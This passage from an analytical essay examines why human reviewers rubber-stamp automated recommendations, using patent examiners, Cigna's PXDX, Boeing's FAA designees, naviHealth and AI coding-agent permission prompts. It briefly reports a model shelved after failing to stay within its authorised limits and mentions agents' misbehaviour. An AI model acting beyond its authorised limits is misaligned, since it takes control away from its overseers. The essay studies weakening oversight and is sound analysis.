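A manager can see a backlog the same day, but a wrongly stopped benefit may take months to come back as a complaint, if it ever does. Naito adds two more symbols, p for the share of items that contain an error and d for the chance that a reviewer detects it. The institution learns of V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). As d falls, it learns of a smaller share of its mistakes, and the low number of rejections then looks like a reason to send the team still more cases. Reviewers may also relax. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and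 colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 14 practitioners and concluded that operators review AI agents' outputs less critically as the agents prove useful. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the pattern.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the day it runs out by 2.6 years. His argument covers only places where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices, and not a hospital whose doctors check AI diagnoses of their own patients. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

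### What promotion does to patent examiners

Patent offices also provide the best evidence that too little time changes reviewers' decisions. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied the US Patent Office, which cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 of the federal pay scale gets 45.1 hours per application, and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the hours fall from 19.7 to 10.2.

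US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a ground for rejection must grant the patent, and needs to give almost no justification for doing so. Obviousness is usually the hardest ground to establish, because the examiner must piece together several earlier documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. If examiners run short of time, one would expect fewer searches, fewer obviousness rejections and more patents.

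Frakes and Wasserman tested this on about 1.2 million applications that some 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012. An examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, depending on how the analysis treated her years of experience. The average grant rate across the sample was 68%. The share of her rejections based on obviousness fell by about five points. She also supplied a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents she granted, which is a rough sign that she was searching less. That share fell by five points, or by two after accounting for experience.

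The comparison isolates time fairly well. It compares each examiner with her own earlier record, so the result can't simply mean that lenient people get promoted. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical unit, and the share of applicants who had already filed in Europe or Japan, which examiners can't influence, did not change as examiners were promoted. Experience doesn't explain the pattern either. Promotions come at irregular intervals, so their effect can be separated from that of years of service. Within a grade, the grant rate eventually fell as the years passed, then jumped again at the next promotion. Examiners also received pay rises within a grade that did not change their hours, and those rises brought no steady increase in grants.

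The most serious rival explanation is lighter supervision. The last two promotions let an examiner sign some or all of her decisions without a senior colleague, so she might grant more because nobody is checking. But grants also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no new authority. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax at those promotions too. They reply that a shirking examiner would have no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections, the most time-consuming kind, and that supervision could explain the jumps and declines only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then slowly tightened up again. Time seems the better explanation, though Frakes and Wasserman observed the hours the office allowed, not the hours examiners worked.

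More grants could also have meant that junior examiners had been too strict, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. This suggests that the extra patents were weaker than average, though it doesn't prove that any given one was invalid. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as those at GS-7. Their later working paper on drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), also finds that examiners grant low-quality patents because of the limited time they get.

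The examiners in the study had a default answer set by law rather than an AI recommendation, and having less time for each application pushed them towards that default. None of them worked absurdly fast, and an auditor who saw that a senior examiner had spent 23 hours on an application would be unlikely to suspect that she had been rushed.

### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

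The company roughly reached its target. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so total volume was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give, as one would expect under the capacity condition. A reviewer may read a good change and have nothing to add, so an approval without comment doesn't prove neglect.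 But that doesn't easily explain why nearly all of the extra reviews ended in silent approval, especially as the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. Review may have held up. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Developers were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features, whereas careless review should have led to a series of bug fixes.

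These measures could, however, miss a decline in quality. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the people and software deciding what to merge have changed. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Faults that make code harder to maintain, or that surface a year later, wouldn't have shown up by April 2026. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests as a whole, 2.6 times against 1.8, and the records don't distinguish old bugs from new ones. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so a merged change no longer meant that a person had looked at it.

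He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say they can't rule out slower harm. That seems right, but it concerns the quality of the software rather than of human review. Reverts could stay flat because AI reviewers had taken over catching errors, or because human reviewers had never caught many, and in neither case would human review have been effective. The decline in human attention at this company is well documented, but whether it did any harm is still unknown. The company also paid for AI tools without limit and had many new code repositories, so other companies may not see the same growth in output.

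Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses 224 organisations and finds that a human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The median rate for changes with such traces was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Human comments per line of code also declined. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes a person made with an AI tool in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.

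*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) provides at least some evidence to the contrary. Changes written by four of the five agents in the study received more comments than changes written by humans, although changes from all five were merged faster on average. Comment counts are a poor measure of human attention unless they exclude comments written by software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of the comments.

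### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Insurance law in many US states requires a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. Its PXDX software checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

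At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. If opening a file and comparing it with the policy took five minutes, the same denials would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors doing nothing else for the two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. So the shortage of review time was no accident. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PXDX cases, and one doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

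Cigna's doctors signed denials of payment, whereas hurried patent examiners grant more patents. In both settings the quicker decision prevailed, but Cigna had made denial the quicker one. Before PXDX, a nurse and a doctor would look at a claim before the company denied it. That review could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small bill was often cheaper. Removing the review made denial cheaper. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

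Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that nobody was denied care, because reviews took place after treatment. It declined to answer further questions. Part of this may be fair, since the reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved. A simple mismatch of codes may also not need five minutes of a doctor's time, though some mismatches do need a doctor. One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the file found the test medically necessary.

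Nobody has published the share of PXDX denials that were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the number of successful appeals would reveal little. The chair of a House committee that demanded documents from Cigna noted that about 80% of appealed denials under its Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, as ProPublica also reported. But those denials were of requests for approval before treatment, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

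Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna's doctors of using the algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The judge rejected some of the claims but left the plaintiffs limited room to continue, according to Hilton, in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, and two named plaintiffs remain. The two sides were still gathering evidence that month. A further *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, puts Cigna's disclosures at nearly 2.1 million pages. Cigna's witnesses are to testify once for both this case and a second class action over PXDX in Connecticut.

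### Twenty seconds for a target

A disturbing report of hurried approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

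Checking only that a target is male would stop a strike if the system had marked a woman by mistake, but it does almost nothing to catch the most important error, which is marking a civilian man as a fighter. Twenty seconds is a shockingly short review, but spending a minute on the same check would not have protected anyone else.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The report relies on anonymous testimony, and its figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's account of his own practice. But the army's statement doesn't show that each target was examined independently, because an officer with a long list of names may not do what the directives require.

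### Permission prompts and release dates

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, bring the same problem to ordinary computer users. Many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts.

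Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But a refusal interrupts work the user wants finished, and someone who has approved forty harmless commands has little reason to study the next one. Many users stop answering the approval prompts altogether. In a study published a month earlier, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Some of them may have already been approving commands without reviewing them, and switched to monitoring the agent as it worked.

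AI companies also face a shortage of time to review models before release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangerous capabilities from several months to a few days in some cases. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. A release date puts pressure on testers much as the five o'clock deadline does on the caseworker, because the launch can go ahead if they find nothing in time. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly. Automation may well have replaced weeks of manual work, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023, and one of its testers told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities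 had come to light only after two months.

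## What it costs a reviewer to say no

A reviewer who has time to read a file and finds something wrong with it may still confirm it to avoid the consequences of rejecting it. She might have to fill in extra forms, argue with her manager, or lose pay or a promotion. She may also take the blame if the rejection turns out to be wrong.

### When doubt isn't enough

Suppose a caseworker in the housing office suspects that a recommendation to stop a tenant's benefit is faulty. Let q be the probability she gives to that suspicion, R the expected personal cost of refusing, and E the expected personal cost of approving a file that is in fact faulty. Despite her doubt, she approves the file if

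R > q × E

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rejection form takes the reviewer 20 minutes of her own time, which she values at £10. She also sees a 10% chance that her manager will take away Saturday shifts worth £600, an expected loss of £60, so R is £70. If she approves a faulty file, she sees a 5% chance that anyone will trace the mistake to her, and the blame would cost her £1,000, an expected loss of £50. If she cared only about these losses, she would approve the file even when she was certain it was faulty.

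Most people do care about something else. Suppose the reviewer would give up £150 to avoid wrongly stopping someone's benefit. E is then £200, and she rejects any file she thinks is at least 35% likely to be faulty. Then the manager brings up the monthly target at a team meeting, and the reviewer raises her estimate of losing the shifts to 20%. R rises to £130 and her threshold to 65%, so she now confirms files she would have rejected the week before.

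Suppose a reviewer has 200 doubtful files, and her doubts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Her doubts are also accurate, so 40% of the files she rates at 40% are faulty, and half of the 200 are faulty overall. If she approves only files she rates below 35%, she approves 70, about 12 of them faulty. If she raises that threshold to 65%, she approves 130, about 42 of them faulty. Her likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely she is to approve a sound file than a faulty one, falls from about 4.7 to about 2.1, although she reads the files as carefully as before and reaches the same opinion of each. She also rejects 30 fewer sound recommendations, which her manager could fairly call an improvement.

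The sums also give a rough idea of which remedies would help her.

| Change in the office | R | E | She rejects if her doubt reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after the team meeting | £130 | £200 | 65% |
| Rejecting takes one click | £120 | £200 | 60% |
| The manager loses control of her shifts | £10 | £200 | 5% |
| Auditors trace 25% of errors, not 5% | £130 | £400 | 32.5% |

Shortening the form does little here because the shifts are the main deterrent to rejecting. Taking control of shifts away from the manager is almost too effective, since a caseworker who rejects every recommendation she thinks has at least a 5% chance of being wrong will reject many sound ones. An office might reasonably want a penalty for careless rejections, as long as it depends on the merits of the case. Tracing more errors also lowers her threshold for rejecting, but it does so by making her afraid to approve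 rather than by making it safer to refuse.

Few people calculate like this before pressing a button, and some would refuse almost regardless of the consequences for themselves. The condition is still useful for working out where pressure matters. Pressure has the most effect when a reviewer has moderate doubts about a file. If she has no doubts, q is zero and what she would lose by refusing makes no difference.

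### The Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers do part of its approval work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing joined in 2009. More than 1,000 of its employees, known as unit members, inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. The law treats them as distinct from Boeing while they do this, and they must act independently of it. But Boeing pays them, and they keep working there after they refuse to approve something. The FAA calls interference with their work "undue pressure".

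In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two civil penalties totalling $1.25 million over events at the South Carolina factory where Boeing builds the 787. Werfelman (2020), in *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*, describes the allegations. The larger proposed penalty, about $1.07 million, was mainly for having employees in two ODA units report to managers who did not hold approved positions in the programme, from November 2017 to July 2019. The FAA also alleged undue pressure or interference between September 2018 and May 2019. The smaller, $184,522, concerned the inspection of a single 787-9 on 26 February 2020.

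At least four managers pressured unit members, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety Oversight* (2020). The FAA said the managers pressed unit members to inspect an aircraft that wasn't eligible for inspection, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them (Shepardson and Johnson, Reuters, 2020). After a unit manager reported undue pressure, Boeing allegedly retaliated by declining to interview that manager for another post. If so, reporting the pressure also carried a penalty, much as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. Boeing called the proposed fines a reminder of its obligations and said it would not tolerate undue pressure. The FAA later announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle both cases.

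The FAA also said in 2020 that, despite the alleged pressure, the unit's members had ensured that aircraft conformed to their approved design and were safe to fly before anyone issued the certificates. An inspector who finds nothing wrong with an aircraft has no reason to refuse, so the consequences of refusing don't affect her decision. Others may have found faults and insisted on repairs despite the threats. Pressure on an inspector is therefore not evidence that her approval was wrong, and a regulator that grounded every aircraft a pressured inspector had passed would probably ground many sound ones.

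However, the FAA couldn't have learned this from the approvals alone. It must have relied on other evidence about the aircraft, which Werfelman's account doesn't describe. The FAA also sought penalties without alleging that any unsafe aircraft had left the factory. That seems right, since an inspector who resists her manager over one aircraft may give in over the next.

### Eleven people out of thirty-two

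The FAA itself then interviewed 32 of the unit's roughly 1,400 members between May and July 2021, and 35% of those interviewed reported problems such as pressure and difficulty being open with the agency, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, describes their concerns as conflicts of interest and a lack of independence.

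Thirty-five per cent of 32 is about 11 people. Even if the FAA had chosen the 32 at random, the true share among all unit members could plausibly have been anywhere from a fifth to a half, and Levin notes that it was unclear how representative the 32 were. The figure is similar to one from an internal Boeing survey in 2016, in which roughly one in three respondents felt "potential undue pressure" from managers.

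The interviewees said that pressure wasn't always open and could come from engineers trying to stay on schedule. One told the FAA, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." That person resembles the stubborn caseworker in the example adapted from Frankfurt. But a unit member who had given in would be reluctant to admit it to the regulator, so the interviews are better evidence that pressure existed than that it had no effect.

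Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees* reports on a later, independent survey that Boeing backed. Many unit members felt less pressure than in the past, but nearly 25% still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 35%, because the surveys measured different things and people's answers depend partly on how well a survey protects them. Even mistaken fear matters, because a unit member decides based on what she expects to happen to her, and her managers' good intentions don't help if she doesn't believe in them.

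### What the 2024 expert panel found

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. The panel's final report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys, interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, and made 27 findings.

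Boeing had already reorganised the unit in 2021 to separate its administration from the design engineers and business units, and had appointed an ombudsperson for its members in 2022. The panel accepted that the reorganisation left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But some remained, particularly through salary and furlough ranking, which affects who has to take unpaid leave when work is short. Unit members who raised safety concerns or decided against the company could also see their careers stall. Some told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently or given them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

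A unit member would find it hard to prove that such things were reprisals. A manager who ranks an engineer slightly lower needn't mention the aircraft she refused to approve, and may have a good reason for the ranking. If she knows that he decides the ranking, he can also put pressure on her without making a threat.

Some of the separation existed mainly in name. Several engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. Each year the company audited engineers' performance of their FAA work, and an engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, took part. The FAA's expert panel thought this could erode her independence. An outside auditor who looked only at the new organisation chart would have seen neither the old reporting lines nor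 the supervisors' role in the audits.

Boeing had a confidential online reporting channel, Speak Up, which it also recommended to unit members for reporting undue pressure. Employees distrusted its anonymity and weren't sure which of several reporting systems to use, so most preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded and resolved those reports systematically. Managers who set pay and promotions might also have to investigate reports from within their own chain of command. A low number of Speak Up reports therefore wouldn't have shown that undue pressure was rare.

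When the panel asked for data on whether the measures to protect the unit were working, Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company wasn't actively monitoring those measures. For safety training in general, Boeing counted how many employees had completed a course but didn't measure what they had learned. The panel also calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

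The FAA also caused problems for unit members. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member in that position could have had the courage to object and still changed nothing. FAA employees also sometimes asked unit members for information beyond their official role, which put them in an awkward position with their employer.

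The rules against interference made some unit members and the engineers whose work they approved hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. The panel recommended making clear that unit members could advise colleagues without breaking the rules. Rules that protect reviewers can evidently also cut them off from people who understand the product.

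The remaining findings show some disorder in the wider organisation. Many employees couldn't explain the company's safety programmes, whose documents kept changing, and many doubted that the programmes would last. Experienced unit members were leaving, and the FAA was also losing people who oversaw them. Staff outside the two main factories felt less supported. Pilots weren't guaranteed a say in high-level decisions, and Boeing was still rebuilding its expertise in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

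The panel doesn't say how many unit members suffered reprisals or identify any aircraft that someone approved out of fear. It wasn't legally required to investigate particular accidents. Its evidence was mostly qualitative, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made a few of them guarded. But the panel interviewed a great many people, and their accounts are specific enough to take seriously.

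### An unfit aircraft and a delivery date

In May 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five, because it wanted to see improvements on issues such as interference and independence. In an April 2025 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether Boeing had met those conditions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). She cited a 2024 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which referred to 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The FAA renewed the authorisation in May 2025, again for three years.

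Four months later the FAA (2025) proposed new fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it found that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards, so q was close to 1. The FAA's announcement doesn't mention whether the unit member signed. If they did, the file holds an approval from someone who believed that the aircraft did not comply.

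The fines also covered hundreds of quality violations, including some connected to the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported the payment that September, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He was in effect applying the cost condition to the company, since a late delivery may well cost Boeing more than the fine. The FAA replied that it had imposed the maximum fine the law allowed.

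The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, the last approval before an aircraft enters service, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. To test whether Boeing could issue them again, the FAA let it certify some aircraft in alternate weeks from 29 September 2025 and issued the certificates itself in the other weeks. After eight months in which production quality findings were comparable in both kinds of week, the FAA (2026) returned the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

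Alternating weeks allowed a sensible comparison, because the aircraft came off the same production lines throughout while Boeing's employees and the regulator's took turns issuing the certificates. If Boeing's unit members had been too frightened to record faults, there would probably have been fewer findings in their weeks. But everyone knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so managers had good reason not to pressure unit members. The result is encouraging about the aircraft, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to a unit member who holds up a delivery when the regulator isn't monitoring the process.

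The FAA has also misjudged such data before. In August 2023 its officials asked to give Boeing the same authority back, citing steady improvement, but the inspector general later found that the data showed a decline in quality. The inspector general has since opened another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

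### Staying within one per cent of an algorithm

Boeing's unit members risked annoying a manager, but staff at naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group owns, reportedly risked discipline or dismissal if they missed a numerical target. naviHealth managed post-hospital care for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site *STAT* reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%.

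For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A target averaged over several patients would leave more room. Ten such patients could together stay two days longer than predicted, so if one needed four extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of two days early. A case manager who acted on a belief that the algorithm had underestimated one patient's needs might therefore hurt her own record or cut short somebody else's care. The target would put this pressure on her even if her manager knew nothing about the patient.

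UnitedHealth said that naviHealth did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helped staff tell families and care providers what help a patient might need, and said that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be true of the formal decision, which a doctor might make under the proper criteria. But it doesn't resolve the concern about the reported target, because staff whose jobs depend on staying close to a number will treat that number as more than a guide.

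Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota the same month, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. The company said the suit had no merit. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

### Reasons only for disagreement

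Refusing can also mean extra work for a reviewer, even when it isn't dangerous. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do next about people facing enforcement action. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported on documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to the report, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but did not have to give a reason for accepting one.

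The Home Office replied that the tool helped staff prioritise their work and that a person reviewed every recommendation. It also said that the tool used fixed rules rather than machine learning. That distinction matters little to an official at the end of a shift, who can click "accept" and leave but must stay to write a paragraph if they reject the recommendation.

It is reasonable to ask officials for reasons when they depart from a recommendation, since a supervisor may most want to check those decisions. But asking only then makes accepting less work than rejecting, and it leaves auditors with no explanation of the accepted cases, where careless review would do its damage. Writing a paragraph is a small burden for an official who is sure the tool is wrong, but it probably matters more to one who only suspects it. Nobody can say how large the effect is without figures on how often officials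 accept recommendations and how often they should. The Home Office could reduce the imbalance by also requiring a short reason for acceptances, or for a random sample of them.

### Blame for disagreeing

The risk of being sued by a patient gives doctors another reason to go along with a machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions of the story, the radiologist had used no AI. In others, the radiologist had used an AI tool that either found the abnormality or missed it too.

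In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73% did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. For lung cancer, the shares were about 65% and 79%. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, participants blamed the radiologist roughly as much as when she had used no AI.

Some of that extra blame may be fair. Software that points to a possible bleed gives the radiologist another chance to look, and a jury might expect her to take it. But the participants knew that the bleed was real. In a hospital, the same tool may raise so many false alarms that the radiologist is usually right to dismiss an alarm. In the brain-bleed case, participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the tool's alarms were false. The participants also read only a short description, while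 a jury may hear expert witnesses for a week.

A cautious radiologist could respond by reporting abnormalities she doesn't believe are there. Her patients would have more scans and perhaps unnecessary operations, and her record would show close agreement with the AI.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside in a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but a control room light led the operators to think it was closed, and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and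 pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over. Elish argues that in both cases the focus on human error drew attention away from the design of the system.

Elish works from a few detailed histories, so her argument doesn't establish how often this happens. It also doesn't excuse every operator, because the person nearest to a failure sometimes made a bad mistake. But it bears directly on records of review. If an office always blames the person whose name is on the entry, E goes up, and by the cost condition the reviewer should reject more doubtful files. That helps only if she can recognise a fault and safely refuse the file. Otherwise she may lose shifts for rejecting it and her job for approving it. The manager who told her to empty the queue by five isn't named on the entry and faces neither penalty.

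### A release that OpenAI called off

Refusals do sometimes prevail over strong commercial pressure. In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The people who decided on the release had seen the bad results and acted on them, even though it meant giving up the planned launch. In 1986, by contrast, managers overruled the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger.

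We can't tell from this case what an individual tester would have risked by objecting. OpenAI's management made the decision, and a company can call off a release without any junior employee having to defy her boss. Waiting was also unusually easy to justify, because OpenAI already had an earlier Astra model on the market and, after a summer of publicity about its agents' misbehaviour, another failure would have been very damaging. A tester who finds a less obvious fault in a quieter year, when the company has no other product to sell, would be in a weaker position to object.

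## What reviewers misunderstand about the system and their own powers

A reviewer who has time to read a file and nothing to fear from rejecting the system's recommendation may still confirm a faulty one because she misunderstands the system or her own job. If an auditor asks whether anyone put pressure on her, she will truthfully say no. She can't report a misunderstanding she hasn't discovered, whereas a colleague under pressure knows what is stopping her and might tell an auditor who can protect her.

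The condition R > q × E, under which a reviewer approves a doubtful file, helps separate pressure from misunderstanding. A manager's threat raises R, the loss she expects from refusing. If she misreads the system's score, she misjudges q, the probability that the recommendation is faulty. If she thinks a colleague will catch any error, she sets E, the harm she expects from approving one, too low to matter much. If she believes she isn't allowed to reject the file, she never makes the comparison.

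### Reading a rank as a probability

Suppose the housing office's AI system scores every tenant from 1 to 20 for the risk of undeclared income, and recommends stopping the benefit of anyone who scores 20. A caseworker takes 20 out of 20 to mean near certainty, but the score is a rank, and 20 means that the tenant is among the riskiest 5%. Of the office's 10,000 tenants, 300 have undeclared income, and 75 of those are among the 500 who score 20. A tenant with the top score is therefore five times as likely as average to have undeclared income, but the chance is still only 15%. The other 425 tenants with that score have no undeclared income, so before opening the file, the caseworker should think the recommendation 85% likely to be wrong.

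Some real tools use ranks in the same way. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to help staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the tool runs two models for every child in the case, converts the predicted probabilities into ranks from 1 to 20, and displays the highest. Other things being equal, a family with more children has more chances of a high score.

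Risk labels can mislead judges as easily as numbers can. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a developer might label a defendant "high risk" at any predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.99. Labels also mislead when the event is rare. If 4.9% of defendants fail to appear in court, someone with twice the average risk will still appear nine times out of ten. Showing the probability instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because judges differ over what a given probability means, and broad categories may make their decisions more consistent.

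Even the Supreme Court of Wisconsin may have made this mistake in *Loomis*, a case about a sentence that drew on COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that an offender will commit another crime. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020), following the legal scholar Leah Wisser, argues that the court took the score for a measure of one person's risk, when it compares people with others who have similar characteristics. A man with violent convictions and a woman with no record could both score 4, although she would be far less likely to offend again. This criticism is a little harsh, since the court also required a warning to judges that the scores rest on group data. But the section on understanding the score was removed from the tool's guide for practitioners at some point between 2012 and 2017, so a judge would have had trouble checking what a score meant.

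### Answering a different question

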